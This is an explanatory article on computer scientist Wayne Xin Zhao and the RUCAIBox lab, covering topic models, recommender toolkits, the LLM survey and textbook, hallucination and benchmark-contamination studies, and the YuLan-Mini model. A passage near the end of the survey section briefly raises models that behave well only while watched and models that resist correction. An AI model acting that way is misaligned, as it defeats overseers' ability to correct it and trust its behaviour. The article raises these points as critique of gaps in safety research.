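# Wayne Xin Zhao and the RUCAIBox lab at Renmin University of China

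## From text mining to pre-trained language models, 2008 to 2022

Wayne Xin Zhao (赵鑫) is a computer scientist and professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Zhao leads a research group there called RUCAIBox, or AI Box, which also publishes its code under that name. Outside China, Zhao is probably best known as first author of "A Survey of Large Language Models" (2023). A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. By 2023 Zhao had been doing research for about fifteen years, mostly on the older subjects of text mining, which looks for patterns in large collections of writing, and recommender systems, which predict the items a user will want from past behaviour and other data.

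RUCAIBox shares the Gaoling School with other groups. The lab's home page lists Zhao as the contact, and most of its news items announce papers by students. Zhicheng Dou, a vice dean of the school, runs a separate lab, RUC-NLPIR, which works on search and language processing. Because the two labs work on similar subjects, a Gaoling School paper on search or LLMs may not involve Zhao. Ji-Rong Wen, who has served as the school's executive dean, has often co-authored papers with Zhao since 2014.

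Attributing papers to Zhao also takes care, since many researchers are called Xin Zhao and this one has signed papers both with and without "Wayne". E-mail addresses can help identify Zhao's work. *Topical Keyphrase Extraction from Twitter* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) lists a Peking University affiliation and the same e-mail username as Zhao's current Renmin profile.

### Education and posts

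Zhao studied computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology from 2004 to 2008, then moved to Peking University for a PhD, finished in June 2014, according to Renmin University of China's English profile. According to the university's Chinese profile, which has a fuller list of jobs, Zhao spent March 2010 to January 2011 at Singapore Management University as a doctoral student, then did two internships at Microsoft Research Asia in 2013 and early 2014. The Twitter papers described below came out of work with people at Singapore Management University.

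Zhao joined Renmin's School of Information as a lecturer in August 2014, became an associate professor in August 2017 and a professor in September 2020, and moved to the Gaoling School a month later. Zhao was also a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research Asia from March to August 2017, at Baidu's AI department from January to March 2018, and at iFlytek's Beijing research institute from August 2018.

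The Chinese profile gives the current post as 教授(长聘副教授), "professor (tenured associate professor)". The two titles probably come from separate ranking systems. Chinese universities have long awarded the traditional rank of professor, and many have since added an American-style tenure track with its own ranks. Someone can be a full professor in the traditional system and a tenured associate professor, one rank lower, in the newer one.

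### One topic per tweet

Zhao's best-known early work concerns topic models, which are statistical models that find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and assigns a topic to every word separately. It groups words that repeatedly appear in the same documents. This suits newspaper articles of several hundred words, but a tweet, which was limited to 140 characters in 2011, contains very few pairs of words to learn from.

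One way around this was to combine all of a user's tweets into a single long document. *Author Clustering and Topic Estimation for Short Texts* (2021) points out that this discards useful information about which words appeared in the same tweet. With so little space, a user who puts two words in one tweet probably means them to go together. The paper credits Zhao's 2011 model as the first to give each short text a single topic.

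The model, Twitter-LDA, comes from Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Twitter and Traditional Media Using Topic Models*. It rests on a simple story about how people write tweets:

1. Each user u has a set of interests, θ_u, which gives the share of that user's tweets devoted to each topic.
2. To write a tweet, the user draws one topic, z, from θ_u. The whole tweet keeps that topic.
3. For each word, the user flips a weighted coin. One side means a topic word, drawn from the word list φ_z for that topic. The other means a background word, drawn from a list φ_B that all topics share.

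To fit the model, the computer starts with only the words and the users and estimates the topics, interests and coin flips that best account for them.

Twitter-LDA chooses one topic for a whole tweet, so it can combine evidence from the few words in a short text. In an invented example, a user who devotes 30% of tweets to football and 70% to food writes, "Great match today, what a goal". "Great" and "today" are common across topics, so the model treats them as background words, and software normally removes "what" and "a" beforehand. That leaves "match" and "goal". If "match" makes up 2% of the words in the football topic and "goal" 3%, while each makes up 0.1% of the food topic, then "match" alone favours football by about 9 to 1 and "goal" alone by about 13 to 1. Because both words must share a topic, Twitter-LDA multiplies the evidence, comparing 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.03 for football with 0.7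 × 0.001 × 0.001 for food, which favours football by roughly 257 to 1.

Zhao and the Singapore team used the model to examine whether Twitter was just a faster news feed. They compared topics from a representative sample of Twitter with topics from the *New York Times*, sorting both sets by category and type. They also looked at how the shares of retweets and opinionated tweets varied between topics. They concluded that Twitter could be a good source of news that received little coverage in other media.

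It is harder to say how much better the model is than its rivals. In the keyphrase paper, Zhao and colleagues ran it on 1.3 million tweets from 13,307 users in Singapore and got 30 topics, including one with "eat", "food" and "dinner" and another with "game", "match" and "liverpool". They judged these topics better than those from LDA and from a model of authors' interests, "or at least comparable", but gave no score for that comparison. The practical advantage is clearer. Assigning each tweet one topic makes it easy to count how often two words appear together within a topic. For example, "juice" often appears near "apple", so a method that counts across all tweets may rank "juice" as a keyword for electronics. Counting only within the electronics tweets avoids that error.

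The paper comparing Twitter with the *New York Times* won the Test of Time Award at the 2021 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR), according to the winners' list from BCS IRSG, the British Computer Society's information retrieval group. A committee of seven chose it from all the papers presented at ECIR from 2009 to 2011 as the one with the most significant impact inside and outside the field. According to Renmin University of China's notice, *Prof. ZHAO Xin Won ECIR 2021 Test of Time Award* (2021), the paper then had over 1,400 citations, and more than 100 researchers had used its model as a baseline or to prepare data. The notice mentions only Zhao, but the paper has seven authors, including Jing Jiang and Ee-Peng Lim of Singapore Management University.

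### From tweets to purchases

Zhao's publications moved from social media to recommendation. In 2013, Zhao and co-authors looked for signs of intent to buy in microblog posts. In 2014, they presented a system that recommended products to microblog users, and by 2018 Zhao was publishing several papers a year on recommendation alone.

A good example of the mature work is S3-Rec, a method that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) published with Zhao as corresponding author. It does sequential recommendation, which means predicting the next item a user will choose from the ordered list of items they have chosen so far. Earlier systems mostly learned from that prediction alone, but there is little data on each user. In the Amazon beauty-products data that the team used, the average user had interacted with about nine of the 12,101 products.

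S3-Rec gets more out of the same records through self-supervised learning, in which the training exercises come from the data themselves and nobody has to label anything. Imagine a shopper who buys running shoes, sports socks, a discounted frying pan and a sports watch. The system practises four exercises on such histories before it tries to recommend anything:

- Match an item to its own attributes, so that the shoes go with their brand and category and not with attributes they lack.
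- Hide an item, such as the socks, and recover it from the purchases on both sides.
- Hide the item and recover its attributes from the same surroundings.
- Hide a run of several items and recover the run as a whole. A single purchase can mislead, since the shopper may have bought the pan only because it was on sale.

The exercises all use mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) and measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Computing it directly is usually impractical, so the team trained the network to score true pairs (the shoes and their brand) above false pairs made by sampling. They then trained it on the real task, in which it read from left to right.

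They tested the resulting method against eleven others on six datasets: purchase records from the Chinese platform Meituan, three categories of Amazon products, business records from Yelp and music listening from LastFM. The table gives NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher the closer the item the user chose is to the top of a list of ten.

| Dataset | Users | Best earlier method | S3-Rec | Relative gain |
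|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 13,622 | 0.3743 | 0.3994 | 6.7% |
| Amazon Beauty | 22,363 | 0.3324 | 0.3732 | 12.3% |
| Amazon Sports | 25,598 | 0.3170 | 0.3538 | 11.6% |
| Amazon Toys | 19,412 | 0.3271 | 0.3629 | 10.9% |
| Yelp | 30,431 | 0.4778 | 0.4934 | 3.3% |
| LastFM | 1,090 | 0.2871 | 0.3583 | 24.8% |

The largest gain is on by far the smallest dataset, and the gain on Yelp is modest. Still, the pattern fits the argument that extra exercises help most when data are scarce. When Zhou and colleagues cut the Sports and Yelp data to a fifth, S3-Rec still outperformed the methods they compared it with. Dropping any one of the four exercises lowered the scores on all four datasets where they tried this, and the two exercises that involve attributes mattered most.

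The test results deserve caution because the system had to rank the true item against only 99 random alternatives, since ranking a whole catalogue takes much longer. This shortcut was common practice, and the team put results for full ranking on the project's website, but researchers were already debating whether the shortcut measures performance fairly.

That argument was part of a wider difficulty in comparing recommenders. Researchers had to test a new method against older ones, many of which had no public code. The code that did exist used different training objectives and optimization methods. A new method could therefore look better simply because researchers had implemented the older ones badly or tested them under different conditions.

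Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2020) offered *RecBole*, a shared toolkit, as the remedy. It is named after Bole, a legendary Chinese judge of horses. They rewrote 73 recommendation methods in a single framework and included tools to convert 28 public datasets into common file formats. A researcher adding a method writes only the new part, while everything else, from loading the data to scoring the results, stays the same for every method in the comparison.

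The toolkit also makes the test conditions explicit. Suppose a user has bought ten things. A researcher can train on the first eight and test on the last two, or pick the two test purchases at random. With a random split, the system may learn from purchases made after the one it has to predict, which a real shop could not do. RecBole makes the split a setting, as well as whether to rank against the full catalogue or a sample. Zhao and colleagues did not prescribe one choice, so two papers that use RecBole can still report different results because of their settings, but a reader can now see those settings and rerun the test with others.

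### Language models before ChatGPT

The technique of hiding an item and training a model to recover it came from language research, where BERT had learned by predicting words missing from sentences. The first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pre-training. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

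Zhao worked with Baidu on RocketQA, a system that uses such models to find, among millions of short passages, the ones that answer a question. Keyword search fails when question and answer use different words. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a dual encoder, a pair of pre-trained language models that turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results gives a score for how well the question and passage match. The system can compute the passages' lists in advance, so the search is fast. A cross-encoder, which processes the question and passage together, scores matches more accurately but is far too slow to run on every passage.

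A dual encoder is trained on wrong answers as well as right ones, and most of the RocketQA paper is about how to find good wrong answers. The usual method is to use the right passages for other questions in the same batch on the same graphics processor. With 512 questions in a batch, each gets 511 wrong passages. RocketQA shares passages between eight processors, which raises the number to 4,095. This lifted the score (MRR@10) on MSMARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from Bing users, from 32.4 to 33.3. The score is 100 when the first result is always right and 50 when the right passage always comes second.

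Because random wrong passages are easy to reject, the team added harder ones, which the system ranked highly but no annotator had marked as correct. The score fell sharply to 26.0. The team checked the top results for 100 questions by hand and found that about 70% of the unmarked passages were in fact right or highly relevant, so the system had been learning to reject good answers. The annotators had marked only about one passage per question and had never seen most of the others.

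The team fixed this by using the slow cross-encoder to check the hard passages and keeping only those it confidently rejected, which raised the score to 36.4. They then used the cross-encoder to label passages for new questions that had no human labels. Training on these as well raised the score to 37.0, against 33.8 for the best earlier system. The 3.2-point gap does not measure the training method alone, because Qu and colleagues took the earlier systems' scores from their original papers, and those systems had started from other language models. The step-by-step results are stronger evidence, particularly the rise from 26.0 to 36.4 after the team removed the mislabelled passages. The benefit was smaller on the final task of extracting an answer from the passages, with 42.8% exact matches on Google users' questions, against 41.6% for the best earlier system in the comparison.

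RocketQA appeared at a conference in 2021, and by then language models were appearing in more of Zhao's other work. Three 2021 titles on the list kept by Renmin University of China mention pre-trained language models, and no earlier title does. One is about compressing such models, and another is about turning structured facts into text. The third is "Pretrained Language Model for Text Generation: A Survey", by Junyi Li, Tianyi Tang, Zhao and Wen, which came out more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The group also published TextBox in 2021, a toolkit meant to do for text generation what RecBole had done for recommendation.

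ChatGPT brought post-training to public notice. This is the stage after pre-training, in which a model learns from examples or by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, reason and behave as intended. In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs and the training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Post-training is one of the main ways to pursue alignment, the broader aim of making a model's behaviour match what people intend and value. RocketQA needed no post-training of this kind, only fine-tuning for a single job. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Li, Tang and Kun Zhou, who was first author on S3-Rec, were writing the 2023 survey with Zhao.

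## A Survey of Large Language Models and the books that followed, 2023 to 2026

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team posted it on arXiv, where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal, so they could replace the text whenever it went out of date. They updated it every few days at first, and the log on *LLMSurvey*, the project's GitHub page, lists ten versions by 7 May 2023. Some only fixed errors, while others added models or whole topics, such as a history of OpenAI's GPT series. Students led the work on each main part, and Kun Zhou and Junyi Li worked on the whole survey.

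By the team's count, the number of new arXiv papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day before ChatGPT to 8.58 a day afterwards.

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | First arXiv version |
| 29 June 2023 | Version 11, a major revision |
| August 2023 | Chinese translation of version 10 |
| 23 November 2023 | Version 13, with 83 pages of main text and over 900 references |
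| 31 March 2024 | Preface to the draft Chinese textbook |
| Early 2026 | Springer book in English |
| 7 March 2026 | Version 18 on arXiv |
| 9 May 2026 | Journal version online, with 355 references |

The journal version, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has the same title but is largely a new text. *Frontiers of Computer Science* received it on 14 February, accepted it on 17 March and placed it in the December 2026 issue. This version has 23 authors, one more than the arXiv version, and about 26 pages before the references.

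### How the survey orders the field

Every version begins by dividing the history of language models into four generations:

1. Statistical language models, from the 1990s, count which words follow which. The counts soon run short, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences and most of them never occur in the training text.
2. Neural language models turn each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. What a model learns about "tea" then helps it with "coffee".
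3. Pre-trained language models such as BERT work out those numbers from the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one list beside a river and another in a city. Developers then fine-tune the model for each job, as Zhao and Baidu did with RocketQA.
4. LLMs have much the same design at a far larger scale. Users can set them a new task in a written prompt, without fine-tuning.

The line between the last two generations is the least obvious. It separates GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, from GPT-3, with 175 billion, although OpenAI built them in much the same way. Size alone is a weak reason to begin a new generation. The first reason Zhao and colleagues gave in 2023 was that large models had "emergent abilities" that small ones lacked, a claim they later revised.

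For the fourth generation, the survey describes how a model is built, from raw data to finished product. In pre-training, developers collect web pages, books and code, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. For LLaMA-3.1, for example, Meta gave 25% of the training tokens to mathematics and reasoning and 17% to code.

The 2023 text calls the next stage adaptation tuning. Developers train the model on written instructions paired with good answers. They may then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the LLM to favour answers that the second model scores highly.

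Utilization covers what users do with the finished model, such as putting worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or asking for intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The last part, evaluation, covers standard tests, human judges and using one LLM to grade another. LLM grading is cheap, but it may be biased toward long answers or whichever answer comes first.

The journal version renames adaptation "post-training", a name that fits the stage's wider role now that developers also use it to improve reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also added an optional "mid-training" stage and a discussion of test-time scaling, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer.

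Specialists already knew most of this in March 2023, but the information was scattered. Most earlier surveys dealt with the third generation, and the practical details of LLMs were in company reports, code repositories and blog posts. The team put many of these details in one table, which shows, for example, that Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 graphics processors for 21 days. Many of its cells are empty because companies had not published the figures.

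Scaling laws are another case where the survey saved readers work. These are formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text, called the loss, to its size and training data. In version 13, Zhao and colleagues set out two of them together. In the first, from OpenAI in 2020, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. The second, from Google DeepMind, also includes the number of training tokens, D:

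L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. OpenAI's law favours putting most of any extra budget into a larger model, while DeepMind's favours increasing model size and data about equally.

However, version 13 mistakenly swaps the two exponents that divide the budget between parameters and data. In DeepMind's formula, adding data reduces the loss more slowly than adding parameters (the loss exponents are 0.28 and 0.34, respectively), so data should grow slightly faster. With ten times the budget, the best choice is about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, but version 13's exponents give the reverse. The advice to grow both by similar amounts still holds, but the original paper is a safer source for planning a training run.

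Surveys collect other people's results, mostly without testing them, so they can be no more reliable than the reports they draw on. From version 11, "A Survey of Large Language Models" also includes some original experiments, which test how different kinds of instructions affect a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and compare several models' abilities. Its main contribution is still the way it organizes existing research.

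### The textbook and the Springer book

Readers kept asking for a Chinese version of the survey. The team translated version 10, then began a separate book, *大语言模型* ("Large Language Models"), in December 2023 and finished a draft in about three months. The book is for senior undergraduates and new graduate students who already know some deep learning. Zhao, Junyi Li, Kun Zhou, Tianyi Tang and Ji-Rong Wen wrote it, and many students contributed chapters.

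The book moves more slowly than the survey. It includes sections of working code and shows how to estimate the memory and time a training run will need. A chapter on human alignment explains RLHF step by step, from collecting people's judgements to the reinforcement learning, and then covers methods that don't use reinforcement learning.

In the preface, the authors say they thought such a book was necessary because few academics could learn by training models themselves, and papers left out many important details. Training a good model with around ten billion parameters took at least a hundred or so high-end graphics processors, and exploring the details properly took about a thousand. Few university groups had that many. A textbook can pass on some of this knowledge, although the authors stressed that first-hand experience was very important for researchers.

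Higher Education Press published the printed edition, according to SourcePulse's page on the book's online materials, *LLMBook-zh.github.io*. The printed edition leaves out some of the draft's material on applications.

Springer Nature published the English book, *Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has the same five authors and runs to 466 pages. One bookseller dates the hardback 9 January 2026 and another 3 February. According to an online description of the book, AI produced the first translation and people then revised it throughout. The English book is therefore probably largely the Chinese textbook, though in the journal version Zhao and colleagues describe it as an expansion of the arXiv survey.

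### Emergent abilities reconsidered

The arXiv survey defines emergent abilities as abilities that are "not present in small models but arise in large models", wording taken from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. Its three main examples are in-context learning, following instructions and step-by-step reasoning. Evidence suggested a size threshold for each. For instance, chain-of-thought prompting improved arithmetic in two families of Google models only above about 60 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared the pattern to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

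In the journal version, they write that researchers have increasingly questioned this view. They cite studies suggesting that the jumps come largely from how researchers measured performance and from the limited scale of the tests. One of these studies is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo.

The choice of measure can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose six models, each ten times larger than the last, do sums with ten-digit answers, and each model gets slightly more digits right than the one before. If every digit has the same chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power.

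| Parameters | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 10.7% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 34.9% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises by nine or ten points a row. The right-hand column stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. A researcher who gave credit only for whole answers might conclude that an ability to add had appeared somewhere above a billion parameters, even though the models had been improving at the same rate throughout.

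Testing only a few sizes makes the jump look even sharper. Someone who tried just the 1-billion and 1-trillion models would see accuracy go from 3% to 90% with nothing in between. The arXiv survey acknowledges that researchers often tested Google's PaLM at only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so nobody knew what happened between them.

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues also argue that good small models now have these abilities. Their example is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they say can be as proficient as early LLMs. It has about as many parameters as GPT-2, the arXiv survey's example of a model too small to do in-context learning well. Size can't explain the difference between the two models, and Zhao and colleagues point to larger and better training data. This objection is arguably more damaging than the measurement argument, which only removes the sharpness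 of the threshold, because a capable small model shows that no fixed size was necessary.

They therefore propose "representative abilities" or "typical abilities" as the new name. They also loosened their definition of an LLM from more than 10 billion parameters to at least several billion. But they keep part of the older account in the journal version's introduction, which describes in-context learning as absent from GPT-2 and attributes the name "LLM" to "this leap in capability."

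Version 18 of "A Survey of Large Language Models", posted to arXiv in the month the journal accepted the paper, still describes emergent abilities as a prominent feature that sets large models apart. It reports the argument that emergence is an artifact of how performance is measured, but argues that users experience success as all or nothing. Someone who asks for a program wants one that passes its test, and cares little which of two failed programs has fewer errors.

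That point about usefulness is fair, but it does not justify the comparison with a phase transition. In the invented example, a user would find the largest model far more useful than the third. But a researcher tracking individual digits could have predicted the improvement, and would not need to look for a new mechanism where the curve bends. Anyone citing the survey on emergence now needs to specify the version, because the two current texts differ on it.

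### What the authors consider unsolved

The journal version ends with nine open problems, several of which follow from the lack of theory. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody can yet explain how predicting the next token produces general abilities, or how a prompt steers a model towards a task. Studies of models' internals have so far given fragmentary explanations after the fact. Without a theory that predicts which abilities training will produce, developers have to rely on expensive trial and error.

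They also expect good training text to run short. Leading open models now train on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, 50 to 100 times as many as GPT-3. Text written by other models could fill the gap, but repeatedly training on it may add less and less new information. They suggest getting more out of each token and generating new data that a computer can check, for example by running model-written code.

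Zhao and colleagues give alignment and safety one paragraph of about 140 words, roughly the same as each of the other problems. They name harmful or deceptive content, privacy breaches, threats to society, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and inconsistent answers. As remedies, they call for better understanding of models' internals, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, RLHF and better tools for measuring safety. They warn that these problems become especially urgent as AI approaches superintelligence and may exceed people's capacity for "effective oversight and control". This warning goes considerably further than the introduction to the 2023 survey, which described the danger mainly as toxic, false or harmful output.

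It remains a brief warning that does not explain how people might lose control or how RLHF would work when human judges can no longer tell good answers from bad. The list of open problems does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that behave well only while someone is watching. The paragraph on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with tools, covers poor planning and recovery from errors, but not what a capable agent might do against its users' wishes. A paragraph on responsibility calls for governance to prevent misuse and warns against concentrated power, but proposes no specific policy.

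The treatment of evaluation has a similar gap. The Chinese textbook lists human alignment among the advanced abilities to test, while the journal version lists it among the basic ones, alongside language and reasoning. The tests it names check whether models follow instructions, answer truthfully and avoid stereotypes or toxic language. These tests are useful for ordinary behaviour, but a model could pass them all and still resist correction.

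Zhao and colleagues explain in more detail why test scores in general are becoming less informative. Training data may include the test questions, so a model can score well from memory. High scores also often don't carry over to real use, where people phrase things unpredictably. Older tests are also too easy. DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, and the authors consider further gains there increasingly meaningless. Researchers keep releasing harder tests, including the group's own OlymMATH, but the authors doubt that test-makers can keep up. They leave open how to define and measure superintelligent ability.

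## Models and experiments from the group, 2023 to 2026

The doubts about test scores in the journal version of the survey began with the group's own experiments. In 2023 its members built a test of whether LLMs can recognize false statements, then measured how scores change when test material gets into the training data. Zhao is the corresponding author of most of the papers below, and students usually led the work.

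### Recognizing hallucinations

Hallucination usually means a false statement presented as fact. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it more broadly, as anything that conflicts with the source or can't be verified from it, so a true statement can also count. For example, if a news article doesn't give the mayor's age and a summary correctly adds it, the age is a hallucination under this definition.

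Junyi Li and Xiaoxue Cheng, who led the project, needed false answers that looked right. They took 30,000 examples from existing collections of questions, dialogues and news summaries, and had ChatGPT produce a false version of each:

1. ChatGPT received a question, the right answer, some background facts and instructions for making particular kinds of mistake, such as misreading the question. In one example the right answer was U.S. Highway 60 and the false one U.S. Highway 70.
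2. It wrote a second false answer after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation.
3. It then had to choose the correct answer from the two, without being told that both were false. The team kept its choice as the more convincing one.

Each model in the test saw either the true or the false version and had to judge whether it contained a hallucination, so guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT scored 62.6% on questions, 72.4% on dialogues and 58.5% on summaries. Giving it relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its score on questions to 76.8%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered that score to 59.6%. Most of its failures on summaries (3,106 of 3,868) involved statements that were true but conflicted with the context.

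People also checked 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers and found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. The team had picked the requests on which three ChatGPT answers differed most, so this figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use. Accuracy at detecting hallucinations is also hard to interpret here, because a model that always answered "no hallucination" would score 80.5%. The paper gives ChatGPT 79.4% in one table and 86.2% in another.

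These scores are for models that are long out of date, but the test stayed in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing the safety of LLMs, includes it. ChatGPT wrote the test's false answers on request, which is a weakness because models may make different mistakes when answering normally. The successor, HaluEval 2.0, uses 8,770 questions in areas such as medicine and finance to measure hallucinations in models' own answers. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, warns that HaluEval 2.0's emphasis on difficult cases may overstate how often models hallucinate in real use.

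### Training on the test

In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), Kun Zhou, Yutao Zhu and their colleagues measured how far leaked test material can raise a model's score. Benchmarks often come with practice questions (the training set) as well as the test. The researchers gave four small models extra training on progressively more of this material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one of them, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, and from a much larger model that had no extra training.

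| Extra training | MMLU (many subjects) | GSM8K (school maths) | RACE-Middle (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| MMLU practice questions | 51.6 | 2.4 | 34.3 |
| Practice questions for all the tests | 52.2 | 23.9 | 61.9 |
| The same, in the exact wording of the test prompts | 56.0 | 30.2 | 58.8 |
| The test questions as well | 96.3 | 37.6 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, no extra training | 64.5 | 48.9 | 53.0 |

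Training on practice questions alone raised the small model's reading score above that of a model nine times its size. The last kind of leak is cheating, but developers can easily cause the milder ones by accident because they collect web text long before they choose their tests.

The extra training also damaged other abilities. Training LLaMA-2 on all the benchmarks lowered its score on a programming test from 26.8 to 8.5 and its score for summarizing news from 8.7 to almost zero. Later training on ordinary instructions repaired much of the damage, but raised the programming score to only 20.7, compared with 28.7 for a model trained without the benchmark questions.

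The experiment probably exaggerates the side effects of accidental leaks, because Zhou and Zhu's team trained the models only on benchmark material. In a real training run, that material would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, but the team lacked the resources to test that case. They recommended that developers search their training data for long sequences of words that also occur in the tests, but acknowledged that this misses reworded questions.

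### YuLan-Mini

*YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models with 12 billion parameters, built by a large team from across Renmin that included Zhao and Zhicheng Dou. The team trained the base model on about 1.7 trillion tokens in three stages.

YuLan-Mini, which followed in December 2024, is smaller and much better documented. Yiwen Hu and Huatong Song led the team, which wanted to show that a university lab could train a competitive model on public data (Hu, Song et al., 2024). The team started with 56 Nvidia A800 processors and later used 48, about half the minimum that the group's textbook gives for a good model of around ten billion parameters.

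YuLan-Mini has 2.42 billion parameters and was trained on 1.08 trillion tokens, or about 446 tokens per parameter. The table compares it with other small models of the time, using scores from the paper.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 2.6 | 1.06 | 408 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
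| YuLan-Mini | 2.42 | 1.08 | 446 | 37.8 | 64.0 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 769 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 | 9 | 2,813 | 7.4 | 29.3 | 63.4 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 11 | 6,471 | 11.8 | 23.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 18 | 12,000 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 60.7 |

MiniCPM is the most useful comparison for YuLan-Mini because the two are so similar in size and data. YuLan-Mini does far better on mathematics and code but slightly worse on MMLU, which depends more on general knowledge. The team's methods seem to reduce the amount of text needed to teach reasoning, but not the amount needed to teach general knowledge.

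The data pipeline is part of the explanation. The team removed duplicates, filtered out low-quality pages and trained classifiers to find more mathematics, code and reasoning on the web. To prevent the leaks that Zhou had studied, they dropped any document in which more than 10% of the 20-token sequences also appeared in the benchmarks. They divided training into 27 phases of 40 billion tokens and adjusted the mixture between phases according to the model's test results. For instance, they could add more code if the model's coding stopped improving.

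They also generated about 32 billion tokens of artificial text, much of it worked solutions. Some of it taught the model to correct itself. A stronger model found the first mistake in a wrong solution, and the team cut the text there, explained the error and continued with a correct solution. Much of the artificial text came from Alibaba's Qwen models, so YuLan-Mini benefited indirectly from their far larger training sets, and the figure of 1.08 trillion tokens somewhat understates the data behind the model.

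The other main problem was unstable training, in which a model's error can suddenly jump and the run sometimes never recovers. In tests on a model with 0.2 billion parameters, the team found an earlier warning sign in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The variance of these numbers, or how widely they spread, kept growing while the error still looked normal.

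The variance grows because each layer adds its own output to what it receives, and these additions build up through the model's 56 layers. The team therefore chose smaller starting values for deeper models. With these values, one part of each layer in an n-layer model adds 1/(5n) to the variance and the other adds less than 2/(25n). The total added over all n layers stays below 1/5 + 2/25 = 7/25, regardless of depth.

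That calculation holds only at the start, since training changes the values. Jumps still occurred at high learning rates, which make the model change more at each step. The team also wrote each table of weights W as α × V and trained the scale α separately from V, which made sharp changes less likely. They rejected another effective method because it lengthened training by 34%.

During the last 80 billion tokens of training, a stage called annealing, the group lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.00005 and switched to better data. Instructions with answers rose from under 5% of the mixture to about 19%. The group also added long documents, which extended the text the model could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 28,000. Between the checkpoint at 1.04 trillion tokens and the finished model, the MATH-500 score rose from 32.6 to 37.8, while MMLU fell from 51.8 to 49.1.

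Hu and colleagues released the training settings, the sources and proportions of the data in every phase, the synthetic text they had generated, and intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers can therefore compare the data the model had been trained on at a given point with what it could do, which isn't possible when a company releases only a finished model.

### Reproducing slow thinking

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning and did not explain the training. The group tried to work out the method in a series of reports called STILL, for "Slow Thinking with LLMs".

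The first, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024, first author Jinhao Jiang), borrowed its approach from game-playing programs. One model proposed possible next steps in a solution, a second scored them, and a search program explored the most promising branches. The team dropped this design within weeks. The scoring model worked poorly outside mathematics, the search was too slow for practical use, and the method did not improve the underlying model.

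By then DeepSeek and Alibaba had released reasoning models whose full reasoning was visible. In *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2024) guessed that o1 wrote its reasoning and answer in one pass, with no separate search. They collected 3,900 worked solutions from the DeepSeek and Alibaba models and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 43.4% to 55.1%, well short of o1-preview's 72.3%.

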